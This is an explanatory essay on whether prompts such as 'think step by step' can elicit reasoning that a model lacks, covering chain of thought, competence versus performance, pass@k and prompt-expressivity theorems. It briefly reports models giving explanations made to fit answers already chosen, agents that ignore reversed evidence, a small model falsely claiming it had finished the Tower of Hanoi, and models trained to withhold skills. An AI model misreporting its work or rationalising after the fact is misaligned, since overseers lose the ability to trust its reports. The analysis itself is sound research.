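# Can prompting elicit reasoning a model does not possess?

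## What a prompt changes in a language model and what it leaves fixed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Prompts often include advice on how to approach a task, such as to think step by step, consider the other side, or weigh the evidence for and against. Models that receive such advice usually write longer replies, and on some tasks they also get more answers right. Researchers disagree about why. Some hold that an instruction cannot give a model a capability (a kind of task it can do under stated conditions) that its training did not give it, so the advice produces only text that looks like reasoning. Others hold that the model already had the capability from training and that the advice gets the model to use it. Both groups can accept that the advice itself adds no capability, but they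 disagree about what capabilities the model already had and whether the longer reply is evidence of them.

### Tokens, weights and training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. What the model computes each time is

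P(next token | all the text so far, weights)

where the weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how input becomes output. Training sets the weights. A prompt supplies the opening stretch of the text and leaves every weight where it was, so "weigh the evidence" can act on a model in only one way, by being part of what the next token depends on. This is less of a restriction than it sounds. The model's own output joins the same running text, and an instruction that alters the first sentence of a reply thereby alters the conditions under which the model produces the second.

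The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably answer questions, and may well follow a question with another question. Instruction training then teaches the model to answer, using requests paired with good replies and often human judgments about which of several replies is better. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and for mathematics and code the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

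An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control loop that let the model take actions, read the results and continue. Research on agents sometimes uses "base model" for the model inside the scaffold, even if it has had all the training that follows pretraining.

### One question, two prompts

In an invented example, a town council gives a model three facts about a road junction and asks whether its new layout reduced accidents. Accidents there fell from 40 to 30 in the year after engineers changed the layout. Accidents at the town's other junctions, where nobody changed anything, also fell by a quarter. Drivers in a survey report feeling safer.

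With nothing more in the prompt, a model might reply that it did, since accidents fell by 25%. The council then adds "weigh the evidence for and against before you answer", and the model writes three paragraphs. It argues for the layout, citing the fall and the survey, then against it, citing the same fall elsewhere, and concludes that the figures give little reason to credit the layout.

The council would see the same three paragraphs on either of two readings. On the first, the model made a real inference. The instruction led it to bring in the other junctions, and that comparison, once in the text, changed the verdict. On the second, the model produced text in the style of inference. Its training data contain many passages with a "for", an "against" and a measured conclusion, and the instruction made such a passage likely. The conclusion would then have been cautious even if accidents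 at the other junctions had not fallen at all.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two replies, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then went through the riddle line by line, explaining that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and correctly chose the coffee bean. Both replies contain orderly, line-by-line text, but the first system gave its answer before any of that text and then made the explanation fit.

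Researchers defend both readings in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University proposes instead that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate text to words a person mumbles to jog the memory, which can help without describing anything. On this second reading, the extra text can raise accuracy without reporting what produced the answer, a gap researchers discuss under the term "faithfulness".

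### From worked examples to trained reasoning

Researchers were training models to write out steps before prompts made the idea famous. From 2017 onwards they trained models on written solutions to arithmetic problems, which worked but required large datasets. Separately, researchers had found that a large model would often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. This technique, few-shot prompting, did poorly on problems that needed several steps.

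Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight example problems with the working shown and placed them before the new question. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example before the question gave only an answer. When the example showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They called this intermediate text a "chain of thought". On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, adding the working to the examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (roughly, weights), from 17.9% to 56.9%.

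The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote chains of thought that Wei and colleagues describe as "fluent but illogical", and scored worse than when they answered directly. The same eight examples produced useful working in one model and an empty imitation of it in another, so each reading had some support from the start. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning. The size threshold has since fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, attributes this to better methods and to developers fine-tuning models for chain of thought. Developers can also transfer the behaviour from a large model to one with orders of magnitude fewer parameters.

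A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, then fed the whole text back with a second phrase to elicit the final answer. For an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

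Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the content of the phrase added to the prompt. It was 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically", 57.5% with "Let's think", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", which was slightly worse than adding no phrase. On a set of commonsense questions, even "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Developers then changed the weights, training models to write out their reasoning without being prompted to. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

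*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a fuller account of a similar training method. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a base model a fixed template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second. They rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format, but not the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew longer and came to include checks and changes of approach. Kojima and colleagues had seen a gain of similar size on MultiArith by changing only the prompt, whereas DeepSeek kept the template fixed and changed the weights. But the exam is far harder than MultiArith, and no one had got a base model to do well on it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

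*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes step-by-step reasoning as a behaviour that was discovered through prompting and later built into models by training. If that is right, adding "think step by step" to a prompt should do little for a model trained this way. OpenAI's advice to users is consistent with this. *Reasoning best practices*, its guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, calls the phrase unnecessary for them and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance.

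### What is still in dispute

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It is therefore no longer useful to argue about whether any language model can reason, at least in the ordinary sense of getting from premises to a sound conclusion that nobody had reached before. Kambhampati, who has doubts about chains of thought, does not dispute the result. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought and kept the original private, so outsiders can check the proof but cannot inspect what the model wrote while working on it.

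The narrower questions that remain are what an instruction adds, to which models, and whether the answer for arithmetic also holds for weighing evidence. There is reason to doubt that it does. Reinforcement learning can reward correct proofs and working programs because both can be checked definitively. No comparable check exists for how much a drivers' survey should influence the town council. Success in mathematics is some reason to expect a model to weigh evidence well, but it doesn't measure that ability.

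*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs of agents on scientific tasks in eight domains. In 68% of the traces (the written record of an agent's steps), the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model labelled the traces and newer systems have overtaken the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. But the agents could carry out many of the procedures reliably, so failure rates this high suggest that handling evidence is separate from executing a task.

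### Why evaluators care

Evaluators test models so that companies, governments and users know what the models can do, and a prompt can mislead them in two directions.

A prompt can hide a capability that a model has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows the distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it, and points out that poor performance need not mean a lack of competence. Kojima and colleagues report an example that has little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model without a chain of thought scored 12.7%, far worse than a coin toss. When the researchers changed only the closing phrase that asked for the answer, to "The answer is", it scored 54.3%. Adding "Let's think step by step" gave 54.8% with the first closing phrase and 52.3% with the second. In the first comparison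 alone, the instruction appears to add 42 points. Most of the original shortfall presumably came from replies that the scoring could not read as a yes or a no.

Published research seldom gives readers enough detail to catch this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Yet the audit estimates that about half of all abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. The median paper also tested models well behind the best ones publicly available at the time of testing. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation (the prompts, sampling or light training used to get a model to show what it can do) is a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates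 AI models, in which changing the elicitation made more difference on certain agent tasks than changing the model version.

A prompt can also make a model appear to have a capability that it lacks or is not using. A reply that sets out both sides before reaching a verdict looks carefully reasoned, and the verdict may even be correct. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested whether agents' answers to biological questions depended on the data supplied, by keeping, withdrawing or reversing that evidence. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy by the usual scoring, but 41% when an answer also had to follow the evidence. They often kept their original answer after the data behind it had changed, and the language models used as judges still rewarded it. When the researchers hid the names of the genes, the agents responded more to reversed evidence. Apparently they could analyse the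 data all along but had been answering from prior knowledge of the genes.

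## What it means for a model to possess a reasoning capability

To conclude that those agents could analyse the data all along is to credit them with something they did not do in the ordinary test. People talk this way about a pianist who is asleep, and it causes no trouble, because everyone knows roughly what would have to happen before the pianist played. Language models come with no such common understanding. Researchers who write that a model "can" do a task may mean any of these:

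- it succeeds with the default prompt, usually the bare question;
- it succeeds with some prompt, perhaps one that took weeks to find;
- it succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts;
- it succeeds after light training, which adjusts the weights slightly.

Kojima and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic scores by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The scores fit two descriptions of what happened, and the choice between them depends on how possession is defined. If possession means success with the default prompt, the phrase gave the model a capability. If it means success with some prompt, the model already had the capability.

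The choice of definition can settle the dispute before any experiment is run. In the "some prompt" sense, a model possesses every capability that at least one prompt can elicit, so no prompt could ever add one. Prompts routinely add capabilities in the "default prompt" sense, which counts only what the model does under its default prompt. A definition is useful here only if evidence could still support either answer.

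### Competence and performance

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" may still know how to conjugate the verb, whereas an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin fails to follow it because they lack the knowledge. To tell such cases apart, psychologists look for performance constraints, which keep a creature from showing what it knows, and redesign the test to remove them.

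Infants, for instance, drop their toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, infants stared longer at objects that floated unsupported than at objects resting on a surface, because they expected things to fall. Chimpanzees may likewise have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. But he still did not acquire its syntax.

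Firestone's example of a real gap in machines resembles Nim's case. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone considers the constraints that might explain the failure, such as a restricted choice of answers, and finds that none does. Those networks are old now, but the logic still matters, because if no failure could survive a fair test, anyone could blame any failure on a bad prompt.

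### What can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They object that researchers readily doubt whether a model's success shows competence but seldom doubt whether its failure shows a lack of it. They use the term "auxiliary factors" for things that impair performance but are not part of the skill being tested.

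Sometimes a test requires a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model tracks grammar, we can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, or we can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf discuss, found that comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model that could not answer in the format required by a test of whether it understands that other people hold false beliefs. The probabilities it gave to the possible completions may still show that it understands this.

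Unequal preparation can also make a comparison misleading. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also have to answer before it has done enough computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as its operators allow. In the test sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Mechanisms inside a network can also interfere with each other. A small network trained on clock arithmetic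 had developed a general method for adding, but it scored poorly on new sums until further training removed the answers it had memorised.

All of this depends on deciding which conditions are ideal. In the grammar case, Millière and Rathkopf accept a demand as auxiliary because it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the skill. Independence is harder to judge when the skill is weighing evidence. If a model looks for contrary evidence only when a prompt tells it to, the missing instruction might be an obstacle to the skill, but remembering to look might equally be part of the skill. Most employers would doubt the competence of an auditor who checked for missing invoices only when asked. If the prompt also states the procedure to follow, it is even less clear that the model has the skill.

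### Trying and succeeding

The most careful definition comes from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from what they take to be the field's working assumption: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. These include the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, and any tools. The word "reliably" excludes luck. They imagine a program that picks every token at random from its whole vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any given text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

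They argue that reliability isn't enough, because a model can succeed reliably while doing something else. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he may be sorting by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In either case he can't detect forgeries. BERT, an early Google language model, did something similar on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It scored well, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Researchers then wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, and BERT did worse on them.

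Harding and Sharadin address this by adding a condition. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. As shorthand, they say the model is "trying" to do the task, without making any claim about its intentions.

One behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. An evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and checks how often the rest are correct. If few outputs remain, there is little evidence about whether the model has the capability.

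On this account, an instruction such as "weigh the evidence" could get the model to try a task it would otherwise have skipped, which is how Harding and Sharadin interpret worked examples in a prompt. Or it could raise the chance of success when the model is already trying, which is how they interpret chain of thought.

A test of behaviour alone cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. In some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so testers have no change they can make that should leave the output the same. Determining what best explains an output may require looking inside the model.

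Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence requires a general method, against those who would also require a model to reason as humans do. On their view, a model that has a general method for addition is competent at it even if no human adds that way, while a giant table of memorised sums isn't competence because it is no use for a sum outside the table.

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when a model succeeds only after training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as average success, well above a baseline, over a range of similar prompts and questions. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. Harding and Sharadin say that, strictly speaking, training produces a different model. But if the model needs very little training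 compared with what it originally received, they count that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. The threshold for "very little" is vague, and a few hundred examples may be enough to teach a simple skill outright.

### One success in many attempts

Another approach is to ask the same question many times. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success, known as pass@k, is

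pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 on each attempt, the chance that all k = 256 attempts fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.006. The model is therefore almost certain to succeed at least once, with a pass@256 of about 0.994.

Researchers compute pass@k for each problem in a set and then average the results. The order matters because two models that both score 2% on a single attempt can have very different values of pass@256. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 0.994, while one that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@256 of 0.02.

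Because p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n answers to a problem, where n ≥ k, and count the correct ones, c. *AGPO* (2026) gives the estimate as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of k-answer sets drawn from the n samples that contain at least one correct answer. *AGPO* follows recent work in treating pass@k as the boundary of a model's reasoning capability, and the debate over whether reinforcement learning extends that boundary relies on pass@k.

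Pass@k is misleading when a model can guess the answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. On the town council's question, a model that chose at random among "yes", "no" and "the figures don't settle it" would give the right verdict at least once in twelve attempts 99% of the time. A high pass@k on verdicts about evidence is therefore almost no indication that a model can reason.

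One proposed fix, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), is to count an attempt only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. In practice, another language model judges the chain of thought. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited the resulting scores and found that they nearly match ordinary pass@k when most answers are right. The average difference between the two scores shrank from 19.7 points in one generation of models to 4.1 in a later one.

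*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) addresses luck more directly, by measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, with most of the weight on low fractions. At k = 256, 99.4% of the weight falls on fractions below 2%. If the required fraction is raised to 90%, for example, one lucky success is not enough for a problem to count.

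### Hard cases

A model can answer correctly because the prompt contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin imagine a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. An evaluator could write such a prompt for every sum, and the model would then succeed reliably "with some prompt". Their conditional definition does not count this as an ability to add, because the model would still output 57 if the 23 were changed to 24.

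A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@k of about 2.5% with 256 attempts and above 99% with 50,000, so whether it appears to have the capability depends on the budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this by setting two thresholds, one near zero for tasks that are practically impossible for a model and a higher one for tasks it solves reliably. The thresholds don't explain the rare successes, but comparing them with random guessing helps. If the answer is a 40-digit number, one success in 10,000 is far more than luck would produce, and something in the weights probably accounts for it. If the answer is one of a thousand numbers, the model is doing worse than chance. Rare successes are also useful only to someone who can recognise them, such as a mathematician with a proof checker.

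If developers have trained a model to withhold a skill, the model will not show it under the default prompt. It may still have the skill, since a different prompt or a little more training often brings it back.

A model that needs a calculator is harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin treat tools as background conditions, so such a model can solve the problem in the "some conditions" sense. They add that a tool present in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and that adding a very elaborate scaffold amounts to creating a new model.

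Researchers disagreed over much the same issue in letter-string analogies, puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did poorly when they couldn't run code. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Webb's group that counting is separate from the ability being tested, though a critic could say that tracking positions in an unfamiliar order is most of what the puzzle tests.

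An experiment can at least show which step causes a model to fail. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes natural capability, a model's performance without help, from intrinsic capability, its performance when given correct results for the steps a task depends on. If a model fails a word problem on its own but solves it when given the results of the multiplications, the multiplication caused the failure.

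### Ceiling and floor

Even researchers who agree on the conditions can disagree about how often a model must succeed to count as having a capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) distinguishes a model's ceiling (what it gets right at least once) from its floor (what it gets right every time). Its 544 questions are easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group is based on a question that at least one of five strong models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

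The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and had at least one success in every group. When the models had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants, the average fell to 86%. Small, scattered slips can produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a probability of 0.97^4, or about 89%, of getting four in a row right.

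The gap was much larger elsewhere. Among twelve representative models, the floor ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% while the ceiling ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, so testing only the ceiling would have made these models look nearly identical.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is weaker evidence about reasoning over text. Still, two people could read the same results differently, one pointing to a success in every group and the other to the failures in between. A council that asks its question once has more reason to care about the worst results, while the best results matter more for deciding what the weights contain. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cautions that people sometimes expect near-perfect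 scores from a model before granting it a competence, while overlooking the slips of humans who have the same competence.

### A working definition

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, since one failure may come from ambiguous wording or a misread answer. With Harding and Sharadin's test added, these give the definition used from here on:

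A model possesses a reasoning capability under stated conditions (prompt, number of attempts, tools) if it succeeds on new examples at a stated rate well above guessing, without the prompt supplying the answers. Its answers must also change when the relevant facts change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

A reasoning capability is latent if the model does not show it under the default prompt but does under another prompt. Success after light training is evidence of a latent capability, but the more training the model needed, the weaker the evidence.

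Under this definition, a long, balanced reply does not by itself show that the town council's model has the reasoning capability. To have it, the model would have to give a verdict more favourable to the new layout if accidents at the other junctions had not fallen, and the same verdict if someone merely reworded the survey.

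## The argument that an instruction cannot create a capability

The town council's second prompt asked the model to weigh the evidence but did not explain how. Sceptics about prompting can build an argument on that omission:

1. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. The weights fix what the model can do under any prompt.
3. So no prompt adds a capability.
4. "Weigh the evidence" names a procedure without supplying it.
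5. So in a model that lacks the procedure, the instruction can change only the style of the reply.

The first step is a fact about the software. Whether the next two are true depends on what "can" means. If a model can do anything it does under at least one prompt, they are true but nearly trivial, and would be just as true of a prompt that contained a textbook. They are false if a model can do only what it does by default, because adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improves performance.

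To argue that "weigh the evidence" is cosmetic because prompts change no weights is to switch from one sense to the other. The same reasoning would make worked examples cosmetic, and those of Wei and colleagues plainly were not. The argument therefore depends on its last two steps, which are that this particular instruction only names a procedure and that a name does not help a model that lacks the procedure.

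### Naming a procedure and supplying it

Prompts differ in how much of the work they leave to the model.

| What the prompt supplies | Example for the town council | What the model must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A name | "Weigh the evidence for and against." | The whole procedure |
| A description | "Compare this junction with ones nobody changed, and don't rely much on how safe drivers feel." | A way to carry out each step on these facts |
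| Worked examples | Two solved cases from other towns | The rule behind the examples, and its application to new facts |
| The full algorithm | "Subtract the percentage fall elsewhere from the fall here. If the difference is under five points, answer that the figures show no effect." | Accurate execution |
| The answer | "Reply that the figures give little reason to credit the layout." | Copying |

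Near the bottom of the table, a correct reply shows less about the model and more about the person who wrote the prompt. By choosing "under five points", that person had already decided how large a difference matters, which is a large part of weighing the evidence.

The instruction "Weigh the evidence" works like a function call in a computer program. A programmer who types "sort" gets a sorted list if some library defines that function, but the word contains no method for sorting. If no library defines it, the program stops with an error. A language model produces text whether or not it can weigh evidence, so its user gets no warning when that ability is missing.

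*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model wrote that it would solve the puzzle step by step and made 22 correct moves. It then put a disk on a smaller one, made 40 more moves, and wrote at move 63 that every disk had reached the target peg. Solving the puzzle with seven disks takes at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six disks.

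The claim that the instruction changes "only the style" is too strong. Even if a model has no procedure for weighing evidence, the instruction can change its verdict, because a model that imitates balanced passages will also imitate their cautious endings. The extra text may also give the model more computation to work with. The argument supports only the weaker claim that the instruction would not make the verdict depend on the evidence in the right way.

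A model that seems to lack a procedure may also still have the skills that make it up. Weighing the council's evidence involves comparing two percentages, noticing that something else could explain the fall, and discounting a survey of feelings. A model might have each of these skills but never combine them unprompted. Whether a prompt can get the model to combine them is partly a mathematical question.

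### What the mathematics allows

Mainstream language models are transformers, networks that rely on a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, attention gives each available token a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the network mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how a prefix placed before the input affects these shares. In prefix-tuning, researchers insert a short run of vectors (lists of numbers), called a prefix, at every layer of the network and tune it for a task. The vectors can take values that no word would produce. Every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

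Say that position i originally gave token j the share A_ij, and that it now gives the prefix the share s_i. The new share of token j is

A′_ij = A_ij (1 − s_i)

Every token in the input loses the same proportion. If the word "tomato" gave 60% of its attention to "salad" and 30% to "bowl", and it now gives half to the prefix, the shares become 30% and 15%. "Salad" still counts for twice as much as "bowl", and no prefix can change that. For a prefix of one vector, the output of the attention layer becomes

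t′_i = s_i v + (1 − s_i) t_i

where t_i is the old output and v is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the input. The prefix pushes the output in one fixed direction. Retraining the weights, by contrast, can rearrange the attention itself.

Petrov and colleagues then trained tiny transformers to see whether this mattered in practice. One learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of the sequences right. It reached 85% when they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, but 0% when they tuned a prefix instead.

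A second model had learned four tasks in equal measure: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Without a prefix, it picked among them at random. With the right prefix, it did the chosen task correctly at least 90% of the time, so here the prefix selected among tasks the model had already learned.

A larger model with the same four skills was then tested on two new tasks. With a tuned prefix, it scored 93% on sorting the digits and adding one, which combines two of those skills, but 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs. The counting task is simple enough for a two-layer transformer to do exactly, but none of the model's four skills involved counting.

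These results only partly support the argument. A prefix could not give the model a skill whose parts were missing, but it could combine two skills that training had only shown separately. If a language model can compare percentages and discount a survey, an instruction might likewise get it to combine the two. The comparison is limited, though, because the equation for shares describes a single attention layer. In a deeper network, the push from one layer feeds into the next and can change attention there, though less freely than retraining can. The researchers also found their prefixes by optimising numbers on examples of the new task, and nobody knows whether a short English phrase would have had the same effect.

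A few months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention component with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. Despite the apparent contradiction, the two results are compatible because the theorem requires a network with suitable weights. In the 2023 paper, the same researchers had built transformers by hand that a single vector could control completely. Those networks looked up the response in a table, which the vector contained. As the researchers pointed out, someone who already had a table of responses would not need a learning algorithm.

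Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, note that theorems of this kind do not guarantee that training would ever find the required weights. They avoid the need for specific weights by using an untrained one-layer network with random weights. They prove that for almost any such network and any reasonably smooth function, some soft prompt (vectors in place of words, only at the input) makes the network approximate the function.

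Their construction shows where the capability comes from. It takes n sample points x_1 to x_n, at which someone has already measured the function's values y_1 to y_n, and encodes each pair as one vector of the prompt. Given a new input x, the network computes approximately

Σ K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ K(x, x_i)

where K is large when two points are close together. This is an average of the known values that favours the nearest ones, and it becomes more accurate as the prompt gets longer. If possession meant success under some prompt, with soft prompts allowed, a random network would possess every capability in this very broad class. But the prompt contains the answers at n points, and the network only fills in between them. For comparison, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that when researchers tuned a prefix for a randomly initialised GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the result barely beat always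 guessing the commonest answer.

### Prompts as programs

The broadest result about prompts made of ordinary tokens comes from *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Theorists call this property Turing completeness.

The proof is by construction. The researchers designed a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s and a few instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a digit, or jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 1. They wrote the program for a task into the prompt, using an alphabet of 23 tokens, and chose the transformer's weights so that it carries out any program written there. The transformer writes out each step because it could not otherwise keep track of the tapes. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form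 of attention that looks only at the highest-scoring tokens.

The theorem refutes the idea that fixed weights limit a transformer to a narrow set of tasks. But it gives little support to the claim that an instruction like "weigh the evidence" can create a capability. The constructed transformer runs a program because its prompt spells out every instruction, and it could not interpret those three English words. Qiu and colleagues also chose its weights for this purpose rather than training it to predict text, and the proof does not imply that training would produce such weights. A trained language model can follow many instructions and may approximate such a machine fairly well for short programs, but only experiments can show how well.

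A counting argument shows why a short instruction must rely on what the weights already contain. If a model has a vocabulary of 10 tokens, reads one token and replies with one, there are 10^10, or ten billion, ways to assign replies to inputs. A one-token instruction has only 10 possible values, so it can select at most 10 of those ten billion behaviours, and the weights determine which ones.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove related limits for text prompts of realistic length. When a transformer fails a task whose answers are much longer than the prompt, a short prompt will, with high probability, not correct the failure. Very long prompts can overwhelm the question, so that the model gives the same reply to different queries. The short-prompt result allows exceptions, and "Let's think step by step" was presumably one, because training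 had already associated those words with useful behaviour.

Yu and colleagues also show that deciding whether a good prompt exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts without success has only weak evidence that no prompt would work. The argument's last step depends on the model lacking a procedure altogether, which is therefore very hard to show in practice.

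### Learning a task from examples

The most serious objection to the argument is that models learn new tasks from their prompts. Suppose a prompt reads "14 → 33, 5 → 15, 20 → 45, 8 →". A capable model works out that the rule is to double the number and add five, and answers 21. The prompt never states the rule, and the model need not have seen this particular rule in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt appears to give the model a capability without changing its weights.

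Defenders of the argument can reply that the weights already contained a method for learning such rules. Mathematical research summarised by Hsu and Lai supports this reply by showing that transformers with appropriate weights can run standard statistical methods on the examples in a prompt, including least squares, which fits a line to points. On this account, the weights already contain a general method, and the examples supply the numbers that go into it.

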